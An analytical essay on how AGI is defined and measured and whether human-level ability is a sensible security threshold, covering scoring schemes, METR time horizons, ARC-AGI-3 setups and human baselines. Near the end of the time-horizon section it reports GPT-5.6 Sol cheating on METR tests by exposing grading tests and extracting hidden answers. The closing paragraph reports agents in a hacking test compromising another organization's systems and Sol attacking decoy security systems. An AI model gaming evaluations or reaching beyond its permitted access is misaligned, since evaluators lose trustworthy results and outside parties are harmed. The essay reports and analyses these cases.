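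"A Definition of AGI" takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most major intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many tests and using factor analysis, a statistical method that groups together tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

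Hendrycks and colleagues use ten broad abilities and give each of them 10% of the total. They divide each 10% among narrower abilities. For example, on-the-spot reasoning gives 4 points for induction (finding the rule behind a pattern), 2 for deduction, 2 for understanding what other people know or believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to rules that nobody has stated. A score of 100% means AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

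| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | None |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Induction, adaptation |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds, images and video |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Made-up facts, some tests of fluency |
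| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning, scanning, some perception |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm, music, some voice quality |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| Total | 27% | 57% | |

Many of the tasks are easy for people. To test long-term storage, an evaluator might ask the model for a grocery list from an earlier session, or for the main conflict in a film it saw last weekend. One retrieval question asks for Napoleon's key strategy in his South African campaign, and the correct answer is that he never campaigned there.

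Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, partly because a company can train a model on a published test. An evaluator with only a description of the task can write new questions or use the best test available at the time. But people have to grade the results, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may arrive at different totals. That is tolerable in a research measure but would be a serious weakness in a legal threshold, where a developer and a regulator might score the same model differently.

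The "well-educated adult" in this comparison is also unusually capable. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every tested area, so many college graduates would presumably fall short. The definition leaves out physical skills and specialized professional knowledge, so it does not test for hacking. The paper separately defines "cyberwarfare AI," which could arrive before or after AGI.

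The ten scores overlap. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete visual patterns, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text instead of images. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja, a co-author of the definition, and Hiscott (2025) conclude from this that the remaining weakness in reasoning is probably mostly a weakness in seeing. If so, GPT-5's poor vision lowered its scores for reasoning, working memory, speed and visual processing. Better vision could then raise the total by more than the equal weighting of the ten scores suggests.

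A strength can also hide a weakness, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "capability contortion." For example, a model with no lasting memory can seem to remember earlier work by rereading a very long record of it each time it starts. They argue that this takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that build up weeks of context. But as long as a workaround succeeds, it is as useful as the real ability, including to an attacker whose task takes an afternoon.

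### Averages and the zero

GPT-5's ten scores add up to 57 out of 100, so their arithmetic mean is 57%. This way of averaging lets strengths make up for weaknesses, so GPT-5's full marks in mathematics offset its complete lack of long-term storage.

The geometric mean works differently. It multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root:

(9 × 10 × 10 × 7 × 4 × 0 × 4 × 4 × 6 × 3)^(1/10) = 0

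The geometric mean is calculated from the product of the ten scores, so a single zero makes it zero. Hendrycks and colleagues used the arithmetic mean, but the geometric mean better fits their comparison of a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, takes up this inconsistency. He argues that a system which fails completely at an essential ability isn't general, however high its average. His measure uses a family of averages with an adjustable strictness p. For n abilities with scores s₁ to sₙ,

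AGI(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

At p = 1, the power mean is the ordinary mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which gives low scores even more weight. If p keeps falling, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati calculates the power mean for every p from −1 to 1 and averages the results, which is the area under the curve divided by the width of the range. A system whose scores are all equal gets the same result at every p, while an uneven system's result drops as p falls.

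By this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. Fourati starts from an ordinary mean of 58% for GPT-5, slightly above the published 57%, but this makes little difference. He also replaces any zero with a tiny positive number so that the formulas still work, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16% when the true value is zero. If the zero stays in, every average with p at or below 0 is zero, and GPT-5's overall score is about 22%.

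The stricter averages are very sensitive to a single judgment. If a grader had given GPT-5 one point out of 10 for long-term storage, its ordinary mean would have risen from 57% to 58%, but its geometric mean would have risen from 0 to about 49%. Fourati's measure reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. The scores are coarse and people assign them by hand, so the difference between 0 and 1 is too unreliable to justify such a large change in the result.

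Fourati supports his figure of 24% by comparing it with results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier reasoning benchmark. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% there, which is closer to 24% than to 57%. This is weak support, because a share of puzzles solved and an average over ten abilities measure different things.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated the main objection, warning that their total score could mislead. They give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but 0% on long-term memory storage, and so would have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total, and say that equal weights are only one reasonable choice. Fourati agrees that no single number can fully capture general intelligence and would report more than one.

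Publishing the profile is better than changing the average, because readers can then judge which gaps matter. For security, the answer depends on the attack. A lack of long-term memory could cripple an operation that has to adapt to a target over several months but hardly affect one that is over in an hour. Neither the 57% nor the 24% reflects this difference.

To turn a profile into a threshold, someone still has to decide the minimum for each ability and whether a system must meet every minimum.

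### Scores since GPT-5

In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5's 57% is therefore not an estimate of how the models of late 2026 would score.

In October 2025, Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He and Hiscott thought ordinary engineering would close most of the gaps, but long-term storage would need a breakthrough about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja later wrote in a note on their essay that newer models had made him more confident in the forecast.

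The research organization Epoch AI has a single-number index that covers newer models. GPT-5 scores 150.00 on it, and Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, scores 162.48. These points are not percentages of human ability, so they cannot fill the gap in the other series. Models kept improving on the index, but it does not measure whether any of them gained a long-term memory.

### Whether machine abilities share one general factor

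A single score is most informative when abilities rise and fall together, as they do to some extent in people. The psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor, g, to explain it. If AI systems had a similar factor, a general score would give some indication of how good a model was at untested tasks, possibly including hacking.

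Krakauer looked for such a factor in the published benchmark scores of 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025. He treated each model as a test-taker and used principal component analysis, whose first component is the weighted sum of test scores that explains the most variation among test-takers. In studies of people, this component typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation.

The evidence for a general factor in the models looks strong at first. For the 19 models with scores on all five of Krakauer's main benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variation. Across a set of eight benchmarks, all 28 pairs were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82 (where 1 is a perfect correlation). Krakauer also cites David Ilić and Gilles Gignac's study of 591 models, in which a general factor explained about 66% of the variation.

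Some of this is progress over time. Newer models tend to be better at everything, which would make the scores correlate even if the abilities had no deeper connection. When Krakauer removed the part of each score that a model's release date predicted, the first component still explained 77% of the variance. Something besides the date links the scores, but it could be that companies train their models on much the same text. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call their finding "general achievement" because it resembled acquired knowledge and they saw little sign of an ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

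The "fall" in Krakauer's title comes from dividing the models into periods and using four benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Variation explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer links the decline to models that specialize in step-by-step reasoning, whose strengths differ from those of earlier models. This is plausible, but the last figure rests on four models, which he acknowledges is too few to confirm a second factor. With four models, the first component would explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. The late models also scored near the maximum on some of the older benchmarks, which leaves little real variation to correlate. When Krakauer added the models to a single pool one by one instead of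 separating them by period, the first component always explained at least 90% of the variation on the same four benchmarks.

His other evidence for specialization is the pattern of correlations left after removing the general factor. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science remained positively correlated (0.59), as did school arithmetic and writing short programs (0.53). Correlations between the two groups were mostly negative, reaching −0.80 for school arithmetic and graduate-level science.

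The method itself produces most of the negative correlations that Krakauer emphasizes. When five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the general factor, what remains of each model's scores after removing that factor must add up to roughly zero. A model that is above its own average on one benchmark therefore has to be below it on another, and the average correlation comes out near −0.25, close to Krakauer's −0.24. The grouping is more informative than the negative correlations, though it too comes from only 19 models.

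On this evidence, language models share a strong common factor on the tests that developers usually report, though it may have weakened since 2024. The five main benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. None tests hearing or long-term memory, where GPT-5 did far worse. A common factor also describes how models differ from one another, not how close their abilities are to people's. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage, so comparing them would not reveal that weakness.

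A general score could therefore help an evaluator decide which new models to examine first, but it cannot safely replace a test of a particular dangerous skill. In Krakauer's data, the correlation between scores for writing short programs and scores on a hard test of general knowledge was only 0.04. The sample was small, but within it the knowledge scores were almost useless for predicting how well a model could program.

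## Why tests of human level disagree about one system

Much of the dispute over whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI comes from how people tested it. Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the same benchmark, depending on the test setup. It scored 97.6% on a set of mathematics problems but 41.4% on a set of automation tasks. Both people who call the model AGI and people who deny it can therefore cite real results.

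### The claims about Astra

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026. At the press briefing, a reporter asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, whether the model could mark the arrival of AGI. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he replied, "I think it might be about this model," and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." He was more definite in an interview that AGI Society quotes: "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang of Nvidia then said that AGI had arrived.

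Brockman was less definite when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally announcing AGI. He said the term no longer affected the company's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a mission or a spiritual idea, according to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu.

His colleagues gave different answers at about the same time. Huxiu cites an article in TIME, published about a week before the briefing, in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not quite at AGI. Altman expected that by the end of 2026 it would have an internal system he would call AGI. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said OpenAI had come 80% of the way.

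Researchers elsewhere were also divided. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI arrived when machines acquired language. In 2023, he and Peter Norvig had argued that the language models of the time were already general because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet or use vast computing power for simple questions. Agüera y Arcas and Bach could agree on all of Astra's test scores and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

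On September 10, AGI Society compared the public evidence about Astra with tests that researchers had proposed, including the Turing test, the coffee test, the robot student test and the Levels of AGI. Astra's results covered several of the proposed components of general intelligence, but nobody had directly tested the model on others. For the Turing test, the comparison relied on evidence from earlier GPT models.

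AGI Society also distinguished Astra's achievements from OpenAI's. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalize and verify it. The result was therefore evidence of what OpenAI could build, but only partly of what Astra could do.

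The comparison also included ten tasks that Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. The tasks range from following the plot of an unfamiliar film to writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. Marcus and Brundage proposed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality, and Marcus pointed to these criteria in reply to Huang. A fixed list and a pass mark make the claim easier to check, although someone still has to judge the results of some tasks. The tasks also set a standard that most people would not meet, since few could write such a book.

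In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus called the model a genuine advance, based on several reports, but said that success on ARC-AGI was not proof of AGI. He thought the key question was how robust the model's abilities were, and he expected it to do best where a computer can check the answer.

### The test setup

Astra's best-known result comes from ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with a human baseline. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested Astra in two setups.

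The standard setup gives every company's models the same plain interface. From one action to the next, a model keeps only the notes it has written. The other setup, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between actions and condenses a long history so that the model can keep using it.

OpenAI had argued for these features in July, after Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official setup discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The setup also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced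 about a sixth as much output.

The effect on Astra was larger. ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much it thinks before acting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

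TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with its reasoning turned off than in the standard setup at maximum effort. The technology site also corrected its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's figure came from the standard setup, where Astra's best score was 62.7%, so the comparison exaggerated how much the model itself had improved.

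Both setups have a reasonable purpose. ARC Prize uses the standard one to compare companies on equal terms, and expects a future AGI to be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings its customers use. The adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 for the 99.9% run compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run, so the higher score did not come from spending more.

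Security assessments should arguably give more weight to results from the best setup an attacker could obtain. A standard interface is useful for ranking models, but an attacker has no reason to keep to it.

ARC Prize had said from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside a test.

### How often the model must succeed

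METR measures models by their time horizon. Its staff estimate how long each task takes a skilled person, run the model on the tasks, and fit a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. Both horizons are measured in the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model spends working, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

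The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β is how steeply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half.

Huxiu reported that raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cut Astra's horizon from 12 hours to 70 minutes. These figures probably belong to an older model. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports 12 hours as METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026. For Astra, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a figure of about a human work week from METR's November update, with horizons doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, 12 hours in February would grow to about 46 hours by September, which is much closer to a work week than to 12 hours.

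The drop from 12 hours to 70 minutes is still a useful example, whichever model it describes. It implies a β of about 0.59. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the horizon would be about 18 minutes at 90% and 19 seconds at 99%. The 99% figure extrapolates well beyond the data. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short. The same results can support a claim of 12 hours or of 70 minutes, depending on the success rate, so a claim that a model does "a day's work" depends on which rate was used.

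The success rate a model needs depends on its use. A company that relies on a model to guard its network without supervision needs a high rate, because a single missed intrusion can be enough to cause harm. An attacker who can easily try again may accept 50%, because five attempts would succeed at least once about 97% of the time if they were independent. Real attempts are not independent, so retrying helps less than this. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so retrying would help only with that last group.

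These estimates are also very uncertain at the top of the range. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The tests then in use had few very long tasks, and the model could already do most of the tasks in them. In May 2026, METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November update, which added much longer tasks.

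A system's measured ability can also depend on how evaluators treat cheating. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model tested with the same software. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR (2026) concluded that Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how its staff detected and scored runs with cheating. Counting these runs as failures makes sense when measuring programming ability. A security evaluator should also record them separately, because getting around a test's protections is a relevant skill.

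### The choice of tasks

OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of an advanced mathematics benchmark, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests how well a model automates work. It also reported scores of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks done by typing commands.

These percentages show how close Astra came to the maximum score on each test, but not how it compared with people. Very few people could score near 97.6% on research-level mathematics, so Astra was clearly far above most people there. But its 41.4% on AutomationBench could be above or below the human level, depending on how people would do on the same tasks in the same time.

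Which model scores higher also depends on the tasks. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee breaks down Epoch AI's index by subject. GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167.

OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. Its GDPval benchmark consists of realistic tasks from many occupations, so it is closer to that definition than puzzle games are. However, OpenAI published no GDPval score for Astra, as the news site EconoTimes noted in October 2026. The omission does not show that Astra would have done badly, but it left the company's strongest claim without the most relevant evidence.

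Models also do consistently better on tasks that a computer can grade than on tasks that need judgment. METR's November update included some tasks that need judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train models by rewarding correct answers, which works best when a program can check the answers.

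Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is very large. He compared horizons at 80% success, extrapolated from METR's chart, with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside the companies. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. These exact ratios are uncertain because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons by converting scores on Epoch AI's index into METR horizons. The direction of the gap is believable, though, because METR itself calls its tasks much "cleaner" than real work. They are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and unclear goals.

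An attack on a computer system falls between these types. A program can often check whether an exploit works, so it is easy to train and test a system on that part of the attack. Deciding which target is worth the effort, or whether a defender has noticed something, takes more judgment.

### How researchers build human baselines

To build a baseline, researchers recruit people, give them tasks, and combine the results into a single number. ARC Prize and METR did this very differently:

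| | ARC-AGI-3 | METR time horizons |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 500 members of the public | Professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity |
| Tools | No code interpreter or scratch pad | Generally the same as the model's |
| Measure | Number of actions | Time taken |
| Baseline | Median of those who completed the level | Geometric mean of successful attempts |

Both baselines leave out people who failed. Suppose ten people try a level of a game. Four finish it, in 20, 30, 40 and 50 actions, and six do not. The median for those who finished is 35 actions, although the median person among all ten did not finish. A model that needs 40 actions would do worse than this baseline but better than seven of the ten people.

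This helps explain why OpenAI estimated, from the official records of human play, that the average human tester would have scored about 48% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize says that humans can solve all the games, but evidently the average tester did not solve all of them efficiently. Astra's 62.7% in the standard setup was already above OpenAI's estimate, so the choice of setup did not decide whether the model beat an average person. The comparison is rough because OpenAI gave the 48% alongside results for the public games, while Astra's scores are for a semi-private set. OpenAI also benefits from a low human figure.

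Pay and instructions also affect what a baseline measures. ARC Prize paid participants $115 for a 90-minute session. They tried about nine games and earned another $5 for each one they completed. They earned nothing extra for using fewer actions, which may partly explain why Astra, at maximum effort in the adapter, used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than the baseline. According to OpenAI, the models were not told how they would be scored either.

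ARC Prize ran Astra in a third setup, where it could write and run code. In one maze game with moving guards, it wrote separate programs to find a route, fight and predict the guards' movements. The human participants had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The participants might also have done better with a computer.

METR's contractors are much more skilled than ARC's volunteers. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But they are new to each task, so METR says its estimates of how long tasks take are probably longer than an expert would need in an everyday job. If so, its time horizons overstate AI's ability to replace experienced staff. This matters less for outside attacks, because an intruder is usually unfamiliar with the target too.

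Leaving out failed attempts, by contrast, lowers METR's figures. Suppose one contractor finishes a task in one hour, another in four, and a third gives up after eight. METR takes the geometric mean of the two successes, which is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. Counting the third attempt as eight hours would give (1 × 4 × 8)^(1/3), or about 3.2 hours, and the true figure would be higher still because the third contractor never finished. If the failed attempt were counted, a model that completed this task would get credit for a longer one.

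ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to see how much choices about the human data matter. Counting failed human attempts lengthened the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. Some tasks had only a few human attempts, and others had no successful ones, so METR had used estimates. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. An error that affects all the tasks in the same direction could matter more, for example if the contractors as a group were unusually fast. If that error were as large as the typical difference between one person and another, it would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

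### Whether trends survive bad baselines

Researchers who rely on these measurements can reply that they mainly want to know how fast models are improving, and that they can measure this correctly even if the baseline gives the wrong level. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor, and the doubling time does not change. ErnestScribbler's results support this argument, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

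This is a good defense of forecasts, but a threshold depends on the absolute level. Suppose a government decided to act when models reached a 50% horizon of 40 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an error by a factor of 2.3 would shift the date on which a model appeared to reach the threshold by about 4.3 months in either direction. The government could then act well before it intended to, or only after the next generation of models had arrived.

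The trend itself could also be wrong if the error changes with task length. METR might have used more skilled people for its harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

Lengthening tasks by the same factor in human time also does not always make them harder for a model by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for the systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady rise in time horizons can hide periods of faster or slower improvement. Fithian recommends publishing how difficulty for AI varies with human time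 alongside the horizons, especially as testers add longer tasks.

### Auditing the definition itself

Better baselines would still leave open who decides which people, tasks and success rate count. Aguilera Briones proposes a procedure called DAF-AGI for examining a definition before anyone uses it to judge a system. An assessor rates the definition as low, partial or high on five points:

- Could competent people agree on whether a system had passed?
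- Does the definition fix a broad range of tasks in advance, so that nobody can choose them to suit a particular system?
- Does it state whether the system must set its own goals?
- Does it specify the standard, including which people are in any comparison?
- Does the rule keep the same meaning over time?

The ratings have no total score, because adding them up would hide the differences they are meant to show. Aguilera Briones gave a low rating on breadth, goals and comparison group to the loose claim that a system beats humans at "most" cognitive tasks. He rated the claim partial on whether people could agree about the result, because a test is easy to score once someone has picked the tasks.

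The assessor then audits the people and institutions behind the definition, recording who wrote it, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rule. An author who gains from the verdict may still be right, but the audit shows when one company has controlled every stage by writing the definition, choosing the tests and announcing the result.

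OpenAI's contract with Microsoft shows why the definition of AGI matters. According to Huxiu, Microsoft would have lost its rights to later technology if OpenAI's board had declared AGI, yet the contract did not originally define the term. OpenAI therefore had a large stake in a decision that its own board would make. In October 2025, the two companies added a requirement that an independent panel of experts verify any declaration. In April 2026, they replaced the AGI trigger with fixed end dates, 2032 for Microsoft's license and 2030 for its share of revenue, so the terms no longer require anyone to decide whether a model is AGI.

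DAF-AGI has had little testing, and Aguilera Briones says independent assessors still need to try it. It also cannot choose between definitions meant for different purposes. He designed it to settle public claims that AGI has arrived, where a false verdict could wrongly trigger a contract or a law. He points out that a definition meant to trigger protection from a risk should apply early and accept some false alarms. A definition could therefore do well in the audit and still be a poor security threshold, because it would require so much certainty that it would apply too late.

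## Whether human-level ability is necessary or sufficient for danger

AGI would make a good security threshold if human-level ability were both necessary and sufficient for danger. It is necessary if no system below that level could pose a serious threat, and sufficient if every system at that level poses one. A government that waits for AGI before it acts assumes that human-level ability is necessary for danger, while one that raises the alarm as soon as AGI arrives assumes that it is sufficient.

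The claim that AI must reach human-level ability to be dangerous is very hard to defend. Whether human-level ability is enough to make a system dangerous depends mostly on how many copies someone can run and what those copies can access.

### How danger can come before parity

The argument against necessity has three premises:

- A threat requires particular abilities, each at a particular level.
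- AI abilities are uneven and improve at different rates.
- A system can often use a strength to make up for a weakness.

If these are true, a system can become dangerous while it is still worse than people at many things.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept the point about particular abilities. They define several strategically important types of AI separately from AGI. "Cyberwarfare AI" can design and carry out sophisticated, multi-stage attacks on critical infrastructure, such as energy grids and financial systems. "Pandemic AI" can engineer and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic. "Self-sustaining AI" can run indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its own existence. A weakness in an AI system is reassuring only if the threat depends on the missing ability. An attack on an energy grid, for example, does not require an ear for music or a memory for films, though both count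 toward their AGI score.

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, recommends discussing AI systems' capabilities rather than their intelligence in *When discussing AI risks, talk about capabilities, not intelligence* (2023). She argues that the word "intelligence" leads people into arguments about whether a machine is conscious or really understands anything, when a system can cause a catastrophe without consciousness or understanding.

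Unevenness affects the order of events. Let tᵢ be the date when AI reaches human level at ability i. Full parity with people arrives with the slowest ability of all. A threat that needs only a smaller set of abilities, S, arrives with the slowest ability in that set:

T(parity) = max tᵢ over all abilities

T(threat) = max tᵢ over the abilities in S

The threat therefore cannot arrive later than parity. Suppose parity requires ten abilities, the threat needs three of them, and each ability arrives independently at a random time within a ten-year period. On average, the threat arrives after 7.5 years and parity after 9.1. In 70% of cases, the last ability to arrive is one the threat does not need, so the threat arrives before parity.

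This calculation assumes that human-level skill is enough for the threat. A threat that requires far more than human skill, such as disabling many well-defended networks at once, could come after AI reaches human-level performance. The gap also shrinks if AI systems tend to gain different abilities at about the same time, and the strongest argument for using AGI as a threshold depends on this possibility.

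### Strengths that replace weaknesses

When chess programs first beat the world's best players, those players probably still had better intuition about positions. The programs won anyway because they could examine far more moves.

Go is a more surprising example. Programs that could beat top professionals misjudged certain large, encircled groups of stones, and players far below professional level could win by exploiting this flaw once they knew about it. Most people would have assumed that a program couldn't beat a champion without understanding such positions.

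The Go example also suggests a possible defense. An AI attacker could have an equally strange blind spot that defenders could exploit, and every copy of the same model would probably share it. But defenders would have to find it first, and the Go programs had beaten the best human players before anyone found their blind spot.

Games suit this kind of substitution unusually well because the rules are fixed, both players can see the whole board, and a program can practice as often as its makers like. An intruder cannot see most of the target's network and may get only one chance at some steps. Brute force works best where attempts take little effort and a program can check the result. Many exploits meet these conditions, but tricking a suspicious employee does not.

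A system can also leave its weak points to people. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the overall gain when only part of a job gets faster:

speedup = 1 / [(1 − f) + f / s]

Here f is the share of the work that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets. If AI makes 80% of the work of an intrusion 50 times faster, the whole job goes about 4.6 times faster. A group that had managed ten intrusions a year could manage about 46 if its working time had been the limit, even though the AI system could not complete an intrusion alone. However fast the system became, the speedup could not exceed five while people still had to do the other 20%.

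### How cheap attempts make up for failures

Low cost can also compensate for low reliability. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a success is c / p. In a hypothetical case where a human attempt costs $5,000 and succeeds 30% of the time, each success costs about $16,700 on average.

Suppose a machine attempt costs $20. The machine matches the human cost per success if

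20 / p = 16,667, so p = 0.0012

That is a success rate of 0.12%. The machine would be 250 times less reliable than the person and would need about 833 attempts for each success, but each success would cost the same. If its success rate rose to 1%, each success would cost $2,000, about an eighth of the human figure, and the system would still fall below a threshold set at human-level reliability.

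The result depends on the cost of checking whether an attempt worked. A program can often check for almost nothing. If checking by hand cost $200 per result, the cost of an attempt would rise to $220, and the machine would need a success rate of 1.32% to match the person.

The example also assumes that failure has no other consequences. Suppose that each attempt, by person or machine, has a 1% chance of getting the attacker permanently shut out. A machine with a 0.12% success rate would get into a given network only about 11% of the time before that happened (0.12 / 1.12). A person with a 30% success rate who kept trying would get in about 97% of the time (30 / 31).

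Reliability therefore matters much more to a spy who wants one ministry's files than to a criminal who will take money from any company, because the criminal can move on to another network when shut out of one. With enough targets, the cost per success would still be about $16,700.

### What human-level ability adds

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AGI with a well-educated adult, and most well-educated adults cannot break into a company's network. A single AGI that met this definition might initially add about as much danger as one more college graduate, which is almost none. Even a system as good as a professional hacker would add only one hacker to the many who already exist.

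The danger also depends on the number of copies. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) of RAND asked a US Senate subcommittee to imagine a leading AI company announcing that its next model could supply the equivalent of a million programmers as good as the top 1% of people. He warned that this could significantly disrupt the balance between attack and defense in cyberspace. If there are 30 million programmers in the world, the top 1% is 300,000 people, and a million more would make that group over four times as large.

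Most of the danger in this scenario comes from the number of systems. The scenario also sets a standard well above ordinary human level, and the cost example suggests that many weaker systems could be dangerous too.

Running the copies would cost money even if making them were free. At a hypothetical price of $5 an hour each, a million copies would cost $120 million a day. A government or a large company could pay that for a while, but a criminal group could not. A group with $100,000 could run 1,000 copies for 20 hours. A million copies of one model would also tend to miss the same things, so they would not search as widely as a million different people. Defenders could run copies too, so much would depend on who had access first.

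What the copies can access matters as much as their number. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish a system's capability, meaning how well it solves the tasks it receives, from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. Power depends on the tools, permissions and connections that people give the system. They argue that people can choose to keep even a very capable system under human oversight, and that businesses will have strong reasons to do so.

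The need for access is a good objection to sufficiency, since a brilliant programmer without a computer cannot attack anything. But people do not always control access as well as they intend. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an incident in which AI agents running a test of hacking ability compromised another organization's systems. OpenAI later built tests with decoy targets to see whether its models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the assigned task. In the tests that simulated the original setting, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the decoys 56% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

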